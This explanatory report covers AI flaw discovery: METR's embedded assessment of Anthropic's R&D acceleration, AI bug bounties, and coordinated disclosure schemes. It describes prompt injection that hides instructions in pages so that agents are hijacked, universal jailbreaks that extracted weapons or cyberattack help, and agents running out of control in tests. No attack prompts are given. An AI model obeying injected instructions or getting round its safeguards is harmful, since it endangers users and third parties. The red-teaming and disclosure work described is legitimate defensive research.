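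METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) opened with this result. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, this index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

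The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Other reasonable choices gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration but called this guess substantially uncertain.

The evaluators could also compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's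 main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

No one outside the company could have made that comparison from public documents. It also supported a public disagreement with Anthropic, which METR was evidently still willing to voice after weeks on the company's premises. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

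Readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern, especially for an assessment largely about what makes a company's research faster. METR freely published its highest-level conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

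Such a table is much better than silent removal because it shows readers where the argument has gaps, though it cannot fill them. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about how to put it together. Cotra wants the evidence made public because another expert might have read it differently.

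Embedding may also affect the evaluators' judgement in ways that a table of redactions cannot show. People who spend eleven weeks in an office learn which questions matter and whom to ask, but they also come to like some of their colleagues and to see problems as the company does. Rotating the evaluators would limit this, though some of what they had learned would be lost. A second organisation could review their conclusions, but it would need access to the same evidence, and Anthropic would decide whether to grant it.

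## Bug bounties for AI models

Few of the people who might find a flaw in a model could get the access METR had at Anthropic, or spare eleven weeks to use it. Bug bounties reach some of the rest, who work in their own time and are paid only for results. Software companies ran bounties long before chatbots existed, and most AI bounties still follow the same procedure.

### How a software bounty works

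1. The company publishes a scope, which lists the products outsiders may attack, the flaws it will pay for and the methods it forbids.
2. A researcher finds a flaw and reports it with a proof of concept, meaning the steps or a short program that make the flaw appear.
3. Reviewers carry out triage: they check that the flaw is real, within scope and not already known. Many companies use a bounty platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd for this.
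4. The reviewers rate the severity of the flaw by how much damage an attacker could do with it, and how easily.
5. The company pays the researcher, usually according to a published table.
6. Engineers fix the flaw and run the proof of concept again to confirm that it now fails.
7. The researcher publishes the details, if the rules allow it.

In early 2025, Google offered $500 to $7,500 for a flaw in one of its most important open-source products. A flaw that let an attacker tamper with how such software reaches its users could earn up to $31,337. Researchers could therefore estimate what a finding was worth before they started looking.

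Bug bounties work best when the flaw is in a particular piece of code. Suppose a customer can see someone else's invoice by changing one digit in a website's address. This happens on every attempt, nobody disputes that it is a flaw, and an engineer can correct the faulty check.

### What changes for a model

A language model usually chooses each piece of text partly at random, so the same input can produce a harmful answer once and a refusal the next time. A reviewer who tries a reported jailbreak and gets a refusal hasn't shown that the report is wrong.

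Reviewers also have to judge whether an answer is harmful enough to matter. OpenAI (2026) will not pay for a jailbreak that only makes a model use rude language or repeat what a search engine would find. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic marked answers on more dangerous material, using an AI model to compare each answer with a list of expected points. A universal jailbreak (one that works across many questions) had to produce answers at least half as detailed as those of a model without safeguards. The scheme makes marking consistent, but an answer could mention the expected points and still get the procedure wrong.

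Repairs are also less clear-cut. Amazon researchers reported that they had used a jailbreak to make Anthropic's Fable 5 find software vulnerabilities, and US export controls then took it and another Anthropic model off the market in June 2026. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes the repair, a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Other flaws may require retraining the model, which can change its behaviour elsewhere.

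The hardest problem in paying for jailbreaks is that anyone can reword one. If a company paid for each successful prompt, a participant could translate one prompt into twenty languages and claim twenty rewards. Developers therefore prefer to pay for general techniques, but someone must decide when two prompts use the same technique. According to Poireault, Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a draft framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which includes a standard definition of a universal jailbreak.

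### A flaw that works one time in twenty

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty covers *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that someone else's AI agent will read, such as a web page. To qualify, the attack must work at least 50 percent of the time.

An attack that works in 5 percent of attempts fails this rule easily. But if each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

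P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 60 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. At one attempt a minute, an attacker would probably succeed within an hour. With prompt injection, the attacker may not have to repeat anything, because if 1,000 agents read the same page, its hidden text would hijack about 50 of them at the same rate.

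The rule does make reviewing easier. If a flaw works 5 percent of the time, a reviewer who tries it ten times has about a 60 percent chance of never seeing it work. After attempting a fix, engineers would need about 60 runs without the flaw appearing to be reasonably sure that they had reduced the rate below 5 percent, whereas five such runs are good evidence that a flaw no longer works half the time. Repeated attempts can also expose an attacker, since the company may notice them and close the account.

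Still, the threshold is a poor measure of danger, and a few attempts are too few to show reliably whether a flaw meets it. A flaw that works exactly half the time has about a 38 percent chance of succeeding in fewer than five of ten attempts, so a reviewer who relied on ten attempts would often reject a valid report. Bounty programs would do better to ask researchers how many attempts they made and how many succeeded, and to base the reward on the damage an attacker could do in a realistic number of attempts.

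*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026, also calls the threshold far too high, but it applies the threshold to every report, while OpenAI's announcement applies it only to prompt injection and the data theft that can result. Under the general rules, which the critique quotes, issues should be "consistently reproducible", but exploits that work only sometimes are allowed if the impact is high and the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke. A flaw of another kind that works 5 percent of the time could therefore still earn a reward.

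### OpenAI's three programmes

OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in April 2023, offering $200 to $20,000 for security flaws. Fortune (2023) reported a day later that researchers had already found 14, for an average reward of $1,287.50. The program paid nothing for jailbreaks. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reports that OpenAI asked people to submit problems with the model's behaviour through a separate form. OpenAI's reason was that these problems are rarely separate bugs that an engineer can fix directly, and often take substantial research. By 2024, OpenAI promised legal protection in its rules for research on such problems, but in most cases still did not pay for it.

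The security bounty has since grown. eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* counts 209 rewarded reports by March 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* gives 409 a year later. Typical rewards are far below the advertised maximum, however. In spring 2026, when the top reward was $100,000, the technology news site DIGIT found that the average over the previous three months was $590.95.

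In November 2026 OpenAI raised its bug bounty rewards. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI now pays a base reward of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT. It pays up to $100,000 for exceptional ones, or $172,000 with bonuses for a good report and past contributions.

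OpenAI launched the public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for problems that can cause harm but are not security vulnerabilities. It covers prompt injection, other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, leaks of confidential information about how its models reason, and ways around account bans. Several of these categories mainly protect OpenAI, not its users. Jailbreaks are again out of scope. SecurityWeek reports a top reward of $7,500.

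This programme has paid very little. The June critique reports six rewards since it began and an average of $250 over the previous three months. These figures exclude OpenAI's biology programme and its security programme, which has paid hundreds of rewards. The critique dates the start of the Safety Bug Bounty to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced the public launch. Because the minimum reward is $250, every reward in those three months must have been exactly that amount. DIGIT had counted two rewards averaging $500 within days of the launch, so if both counts are right, OpenAI had probably paid about $2,000 in total by June.

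Such a low total could mean that OpenAI's agents are hard to exploit, which is the most likely explanation according to the critique. It could also mean that few people looked, or that OpenAI rejected reports it should have paid for. OpenAI doesn't publish what it rejects, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. The low rewards may also discourage skilled people from looking.

OpenAI pays for biology jailbreaks through a programme with restricted entry. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to make GPT-5 answer ten questions about biology and chemistry with a single jailbreak prompt. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000. A later round, for GPT-5.5, offered $25,000 for five questions. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into an ongoing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000. Participants apply with their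 name, affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure agreement. After 27 July, the programme no longer rewarded jailbreaks unless they worked on GPT-5.6.

### Anthropic's invitation-only rounds

Anthropic has run jailbreak bounties since at least August 2024, when it offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and gave participants access to safeguards it had not yet released. The results that Sharma and colleagues published are among the most detailed for any AI bounty.

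Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers, small AI systems that check the model's inputs and outputs. Participants received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic counts 183 active participants over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent about 26 hours each, or 4,720 hours in total, with a 90 percent confidence interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400 hours.

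No participant got the prototype to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. When the researchers required detail similar to the unguarded model's, no participant got more than six answers. But the prototype refused far more requests than later versions, so the result didn't show that a product people would want to use could be equally secure.

One report at first looked like a complete success, but the researchers traced it to a programming error that let participants keep receiving text briefly after a classifier had flagged it. The bounty therefore found a serious flaw in the software around the classifiers rather than in the classifiers themselves.

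In February 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long public demonstration of the system, with eight levels to pass. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part. Four teams passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and shared $55,000.

In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) held another private round, with rewards of up to $25,000, and then moved its participants to a continuing programme. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Accepted participants get free access to a copy of the latest guarded model. Some people may join only for the free access, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a later round, excluded users from its count of attack queries if the classifiers refused 5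 percent or less of what they sent.

In May 2026 Anthropic closed its old channel for reporting ordinary security flaws and sent researchers to a separate bounty (Anthropic, 2026). In July it added a programme on HackerOne where researchers can submit jailbreaks that make Fable 5 help with cyberattacks.

### What the other developers pay for

Google's bug bounty treats AI flaws much as OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty does. According to the June critique, Google pays up to $20,000 when someone makes one of its AI products take harmful actions or leak a user's private data, and it also rewards attacks that steal a model's parameters. It does not pay for jailbreaks that produce forbidden text or for false statements by a model.

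In October 2023 Microsoft opened a bounty of up to $15,000 for security flaws in its AI-powered Bing search, and it later extended the bounty to its Copilot assistant. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers and found that Meta paid only for privacy and security issues, such as training data extraction, while xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had no comparable programme.

| Programme | Main target | Who can take part | Top reward | Terms as of |
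|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Security flaws in products | Public | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | November 2026 |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked or harmful agents; no jailbreaks | Public | $7,500 | March 2026 |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks in biology | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement | $50,000 | July 2026 |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks in biology | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement | $35,000 | June 2026 |
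| Google's AI bounty | Harmful actions, data leaks, model theft; no jailbreaks | Public | $20,000 | June 2026 |
| Microsoft's AI bounty | Security flaws in AI-powered Bing | Public | $15,000 | October 2023 |
| Meta | Privacy and security flaws | Public | Varies by flaw | July 2025 |
| xAI | No programme for model flaws | – | – | July 2025 |

Companies also sponsor contests run by others. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a prompt-injection contest in autumn 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants attacked agents in simulated environments, and the rules required a human to direct each agent. Gray Swan bars anyone who lets an agent run out of control, a sensible precaution after the accidents in that summer's cyber tests.

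The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. In 2024 skilled contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical skill, so fewer people are now able and willing to do it. He has a commercial interest in saying so, since Gray Swan sells testing and recruits its best contestants for it, but the change is plausible. It would weaken one of the main attractions of a bounty, that almost anyone might find something.

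### Narrow scope and secrecy

OpenAI gives a practical reason for limiting the scope of its bug bounty. Under its rules, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, the purpose is "to reward for bug fixes", and OpenAI cannot pay for "requests for general product improvements". A report must therefore identify clear steps that would solve the problem. Without such a rule, OpenAI could receive many reports of offensive or mistaken answers that are real but of little help to engineers.

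However, the scope favours flaws that are easy to fix over flaws that do the most harm. Giving worse medical advice to people who write in poor English is a serious flaw, but a researcher who finds it may not know what fix to recommend. The June critique proposes that companies pay for almost any flaw that could cause substantial harm, unless the user was simply careless. That would be expensive, though a developer could limit the cost with a fixed annual budget.

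Anthropic said it kept its May 2025 round invitation-only to give participants timely feedback. Restricting entry also keeps out people who want the dangerous answers more than the reward. But it favours people with a track record in the field, and the critique suggests a harmless practice task as another way to qualify.

A confidentiality agreement is easy to justify while a jailbreak still works, especially one that reveals how to make a weapon. Keeping the test questions secret also stops people outside the programme from preparing for them. But Anthropic forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without its consent even after it has fixed them. It also decides what counts as a substantial finding at its "sole criteria and discretion". A participant who thinks Anthropic has wrongly rejected a jailbreak therefore can't publish it for others to judge. An independent referee who could see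 the rejected reports would solve this without publishing anything dangerous.

### Bounties for bias

Few of these programmes reward evidence that a system treats some groups worse than others. The best-known exception is Twitter's summer 2021 contest on an algorithm that chose which part of a photograph to show in a preview. Users had complained that it favoured white faces. Twitter published the code, so participants could examine the model itself instead of only sending it pictures, and offered a first prize of $3,500.

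Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won Twitter's contest to find harms in its image-cropping algorithm. He altered computer-generated faces in small steps, keeping changes that raised the algorithm's score. The faces tended to become slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. Other entrants found that the algorithm was more likely to crop out people with white hair and that it favored Latin script over Arabic. Judges scored entries on the kind of harm, how many people it might affect and how well the entrant had supported the claim. Twitter had already begun to phase out automatic cropping, so it risked less than a company testing a product it depended on.

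Later contests have moved away from testing a single company's product. In January 2024 the US Department of Defense offered $24,000 in prizes for evidence of bias in an open-source chatbot. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led the team behind Twitter's contest, co-founded Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that has run bias bounties in which participants build tools to detect a problem. A company gains less from these contests than from a report about its own product, but it can't veto their subject.

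Bias reports need more evidence than most security reports, because a single unfair crop proves little. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth proposed a way to automate both the checking and the repair in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (2022). A participant submits a group of people, g, and a model, h, that makes fewer mistakes on that group than the current model, f. The organiser tests both on data the participant hasn't seen and accepts the report if

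(share of people in g) × (error of f on g − error of h on g) ≥ ε

where ε is a minimum improvement set in advance. The system then uses h for people in the group and f for everyone else. Suppose a group makes up 10 percent of applicants and the new model cuts its error rate from 30 to 15 percent. The overall error falls by 1.5 percentage points, enough to pass if ε is 0.01. Every accepted report lowers the overall error by at least ε, so with that setting the organiser can never have to pay for more than 100.

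This solves the problems of judgement and repair, but only for predictions that later prove right or wrong, such as whether a borrower repays a loan. A chatbot's career advice can't be checked this way. Even the loan data may be unfair if a bank refused most applicants from one group and never learned whether they would have repaid.

### AI-written reports

AI models can now write convincing vulnerability reports in seconds, and a reward gives people a reason to send them without checking. Software bounties have suffered most so far. According to the Linux news site LWN, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, required reporters to declare any use of AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Bans failed because people opened new accounts, and public shaming helped only somewhat. The project stopped paying for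 reports at the start of February 2026.

Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate. Almost all were written with some help from AI, but most were now very good. About 15 or 16 percent described a confirmed vulnerability, a share similar to that in the years before AI-written reports, and many of the others pointed to ordinary bugs.

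Improving the quality of reports doesn't reduce the work of handling them. HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays people for finding flaws in open-source software, because AI was speeding up reporting beyond what recipients could sort and fix (Privacy Guides, *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty*, 2026). Fifty reports of real flaws can be harder for a small project to deal with than fifty worthless ones, because somebody has to fix the flaws.

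From 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bug bounty, saying that the vast majority of automated submissions were not valid. The pause covers only that category of report, as Markovic (2026) explains in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, although Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, describes it as a suspension of the programme. Garland also reports that Intel, which paid up to $150,000, has suspended its own programme. Google has promised an update in early 2027.

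The difference between curl and Google suggests that money attracts many of the worthless reports, since curl's reports improved after it stopped paying. This is weak evidence, because AI tools also got better over the same months and curl changed its reporting platform twice. OpenAI instead added a bonus for high-quality reports in its November rules, which leaves more of the checking to the people who submit them. It says a reliable proof of concept helps engineers isolate the bug.

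Private AI bounties are somewhat better protected because they screen applicants and can automatically mark answers to fixed questions. A public bounty for bias or harmful advice would have neither advantage, so people would have to read and judge each report. This is probably the strongest practical argument for the narrow scope that critics dislike.

### What an unclaimed reward means

As with a penetration test, one valid report proves that a flaw exists, but an unclaimed reward is much weaker evidence that there is none. The rule of three, which gives an upper limit on a failure rate after a series of tests with no failures, can also be applied to hours of effort. If participants spend 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and every hour has the same small chance of success, an observer can be 95 percent confident that this kind of search succeeds less than once per 1,000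 hours on average.

Even if finding a universal jailbreak takes an average of 1,000 hours, a thousand people using a public chatbot can put in that much time in an hour. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge spent about 3,700 hours on it. At one success per 1,000 hours, the chance that they would find at least one universal jailbreak was more than 97 percent, and they did find one. The comparison is loose, because the questions differed from those in the private round and experts achieve more in an hour than beginners. But it shows how a system can withstand two months of attack by invited specialists and still be jailbroken within a week of opening to the public.

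The reward also has to be worth claiming, because someone who discovers a way to extract weapons information could instead sell it, keep it or post it for admiration without signing a confidentiality agreement. The most consequential finding of the year, a jailbreak that led to export controls, came from researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude, rather than from a bounty hunter.

Developers could make an unclaimed reward more informative by publishing the number of participants, the hours they spent, the reports they submitted and the reasons for rejecting them. Anthropic published much of this for its first large round without revealing how to repeat any attack. OpenAI has announced the size of the reward for its biology programme but not whether anyone has won it.

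## Reporting flaws and coordinating their repair

A jailbreak that works on one company's chatbot often works on its rivals' chatbots too, but a developer's bounty normally covers only its own products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that, of five developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, mostly for people they have accepted into a programme. Google and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) gives an email address.

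Barton-Cooper used that address in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. Both authors test models themselves and would gain from better channels, but anyone can check their description against the developers' published rules.

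Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, said in the 2025 talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* that people who find a flaw tend to keep quiet, email one company or post it on social media. Keeping quiet leaves every affected model exposed, emailing one company leaves the others' models exposed, and posting publicly alerts attackers at the same time as developers.

### How software companies handle it

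Software security has a routine for flaws that several companies share. Each company publishes a contact point, often in a file called security.txt on its website. A vulnerability can receive an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, so that everyone working on it can refer to it unambiguously. If many products are affected, or a company doesn't answer, the finder can turn to a coordinating body. The best known, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, has taken reports since 1988. It contacts the affected companies, helps them agree on a fix and publishes a note. The finder may publish the flaw once a deadline passes, so a company can't bury the report.

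Ninety days has been a common deadline for fixing a reported flaw, though the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports, allows 120. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces much shorter limits for the bugs it finds in other organisations' software. From January 2027, those organisations will have 30 days to fix serious flaws and 45 for the rest, and Anthropic will aim to call in an outside coordinator if it gets no reply within 15 days. Its reason is that when one AI model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

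According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security firm Calif found a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another firm, Wiz, found it independently. PHP's maintainers led the repair while Cloudflare and others prepared protections, and the flaw became public only afterwards, in October 2026.

According to *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, Google Chrome's developers fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Flaws whose reports credited an AI system took 16 to 26 days. But most of the flaws that finders report in bulk to outside maintainers remain unfixed, so a good reporting system is not enough if nobody has time to make the repairs.

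### The 2025 proposal

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, the paper by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues behind Longpre's talk, sets out a version of this routine for AI. Its 34 authors include people from universities, AI companies and security firms. They want researchers to submit standard flaw reports, developers to run disclosure programmes, and a new body to pass each report to everyone who needs it.

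In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel outline a flaw report that identifies the system, gives the time, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names any policy the flaw violates, and carries tags that help the developer set priorities. If the flaw lies in a model's answers, the report should also state how often the bad answer appears.

Developers would publish rules of engagement telling researchers what they may do while testing, and promise not to take legal action against those who follow them. Some companies already have such rules, but vague ones can deter the research they are meant to allow. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) quotes a policy that forbids "any actions that could potentially harm our LLM systems", which a cautious researcher might take to cover ordinary red teaming.

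The disclosure programmes would accept reports of safety and trustworthiness flaws as well as security flaws, and might pay for some of them. Longpre and Appel recommend platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which would let researchers report anonymously and stay in touch with the developer during the repair. This is harder to do by email. Staff from both companies co-wrote the paper, and both companies would gain business from the idea.

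A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to the affected developers and, where relevant, to suppliers of training data, sites that host models, app makers and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, it would set a publication date and handle requests for more time.

### A report on an invented flaw

The following report concerns a harmless flaw in two imaginary models, Larch 4 and Rowan 2, made by different companies.

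| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Systems | Larch 4 (website), Rowan 2 (API), and a travel app built on Larch 4 |
| Date and place | 3 to 5 November 2026, United Kingdom |
| Description | When a user asks for a timetable in 24-hour form, the model turns 12:15 a.m. into 12:15 instead of 00:15 |
| Steps to reproduce | Start a new chat, paste a timetable with a departure between midnight and 1 a.m., and ask for 24-hour times |
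| Frequency | Larch 4: 62 of 200 timetables wrong (31 percent). Rowan 2: 54 of 200 (27 percent) |
| Comparison | With departures after 1 a.m. only, each model got 2 of 200 timetables wrong |
| Intended behaviour | Both developers advertise their models for planning trips |
| Harm | None known; a traveller could miss a night bus |
| Malicious use | Unlikely |
| Tags | Accuracy; low severity |
| Evidence | 180 of the timetables for each model, with the answers; the finder has kept back 20 to test a repair |
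| Publication | In two weeks |

The frequencies save the developers work. A screenshot of one wrong answer could be a fluke, but 62 errors in 200 attempts put Larch 4's error rate between 25 and 37 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The comparison suggests that the problem is specific to the hour after midnight rather than timetables generally. Because the finder tested both models, neither company has to guess whether the other should know.

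### One flaw in eight services

In spring 2025 the CERT Coordination Center handled two jailbreaks, reported by different people, that each worked on many chatbots with almost the same wording. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight services affected by the first, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and seven affected by the second.

CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published its note on 25 April, so the first five companies had 50 days' warning and X had 17. One report to a coordinator reached at least seven companies, and the 2025 proposal is intended to make this kind of sharing routine.

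The public record of the repair is much less detailed. According to the note, affected companies made statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. But the note contains a statement only from DeepSeek, and records that CERT/CC had received none from the other six. It gives no dates for the changes and doesn't identify the companies that made them.

DeepSeek disputed the classification, calling the first technique "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a vulnerability in the system's architecture. It also said that the model had invented the supposedly leaked internal settings in the example. The note lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by that jailbreak, even though the company accepted in its statement that the technique was a jailbreak. Users would learn little from that label about whether the prompt still worked on DeepSeek.

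### Where the software routine fits badly

With ordinary software, the company that wrote the faulty code usually has to fix it. But a flaw in a base model may appear in dozens of products whose makers can't change the model. The maker of the imaginary travel app could add an instruction about midnight, but every other app built on Larch 4 would still have the flaw. Only Larch's developer could correct the model, and the app's users may not know which model it runs on. Piao and colleagues want app makers either to forward reports to the model's developer or to name the models they use and tell researchers where to report flaws in them.

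Developers also need to know exactly which product failed. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, note that people use Claude through a website, an API and other companies' products, in several versions and modes. Most of the reporting forms they studied ask only for the model's name or have people describe the rest in a free-text box.

Developers often do not accept that a reported problem is a flaw. Piao and colleagues recorded what the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies explicitly included or excluded. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, but only three of the eleven that mentioned jailbreaks accepted them, as did one of the seven that mentioned false statements by a model. Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that a complete fix may be impossible. The first reason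 makes sense for rude language but not for weapons instructions, which can hurt other people. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute the second, since some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples.

A trial at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024 tried to settle such disputes in advance. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how 495 people tested OLMo, an openly available language model, and filed 200 flaw reports over two days. A flaw meant any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope, and an independent panel ruled on disagreements. This arrangement takes the decision away from the developer, but it requires a fairly precise statement of what the model is for. Few developers of general chatbots would want to write one, since it would also show critics where the product falls short.

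Repairs are hard to confirm from outside because the developer may update the product without announcing a new version, or may have trained the model only on the examples in the report. The non-profit evaluator Transluce may therefore withhold some of its test inputs, according to its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. In the timetable case, the 20 unseen timetables are enough to expose a repair that did nothing for new ones, but too few to show that the flaw is gone.

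If a company has published a model's weights, it can't repair the copies that other people have downloaded. A deadline for repairs then does little to protect users of those copies, and publishing the details of a dangerous flaw might help only attackers.

Transluce treats security vulnerabilities differently from behavioural flaws such as flattery or manipulation. It generally publishes vulnerabilities in public systems within 60 days of telling the developer, but may withhold details that would mainly help attackers. For behavioural flaws, it decides case by case whether to notify the developer first, because early publication may help people choose a safer product. This seems better than a single deadline. Keeping the timetable flaw secret protects nobody, so a two-week wait before publishing it is a courtesy to the developers.

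For dangerous jailbreaks, Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest confidentiality agreements that cover the full prompts and harmful answers but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a reasonable period. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers. Anthropic's biology bounty forbids disclosure without consent, even after a repair. That is much stricter than this proposal and than the deadlines Anthropic sets for disclosing flaws in other people's software. The danger of weapons information justifies keeping the prompt secret, but it hardly justifies concealing the fact that someone found a jailbreak.

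FLARE-AI, a reporting tool that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built, asks at the start whether a report involves child sexual abuse material, which is illegal even to possess. If it does, the tool directs the person to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report.

A finding may also concern a harmful task that a model does well. If a model is good at hacking hospital equipment, hospitals and the equipment's manufacturers need to know, regardless of how the model's developer responds. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a clearinghouse that would collect evidence of such abilities and pass important reports to the people who could prepare defences.

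### What exists now

Of the companies Piao and colleagues studied, 36 percent had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18 percent mentioned AI flaws in their policies, though 48 percent of model developers did. The figures go up to August 2025, and some companies have opened channels since. Anthropic's cyber-jailbreak programme for Fable 5 requires no confidentiality agreement. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it lets researchers tell other affected companies and publish once they have agreed a date with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing and covers only one kind of harm, but it is otherwise close to the 2025 proposal.

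FLARE-AI is the most direct attempt to carry out the rest of the proposal. Its designers compared 12 existing forms and reporting schemes, which had between 7 and 53 fields, and found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors. They also consulted 49 experts. The resulting form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows people only the questions relevant to their case. It produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and the user chooses who should receive it.

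When *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the release in July, the tool was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It connects to CERT/CC, among other bodies. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC staff will review the reports and arrange disclosure with affected companies where they think it warranted. They can also issue CVE identifiers. This would do much of what the proposed centre was meant to do, without creating a new organisation.

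Easier reporting has drawbacks. Security researchers warned FLARE-AI's designers that near-identical reports could flood the system, and software maintainers' experience suggests that this concern is justified. A central collection of unrepaired flaws would also attract attackers, so FLARE-AI does not store the reports itself.

The AI Incident Database, which draws heavily on news coverage, held 1,130 incidents up to December 2024. Piao and colleagues linked 320 of these to companies in their sample and found that about 41 percent involved discrimination, toxic content or misinformation. Only 5 percent of the companies accepted reports of such problems. News coverage probably exaggerates the 41 percent figure, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people have no obvious place to report many of the failures they notice.

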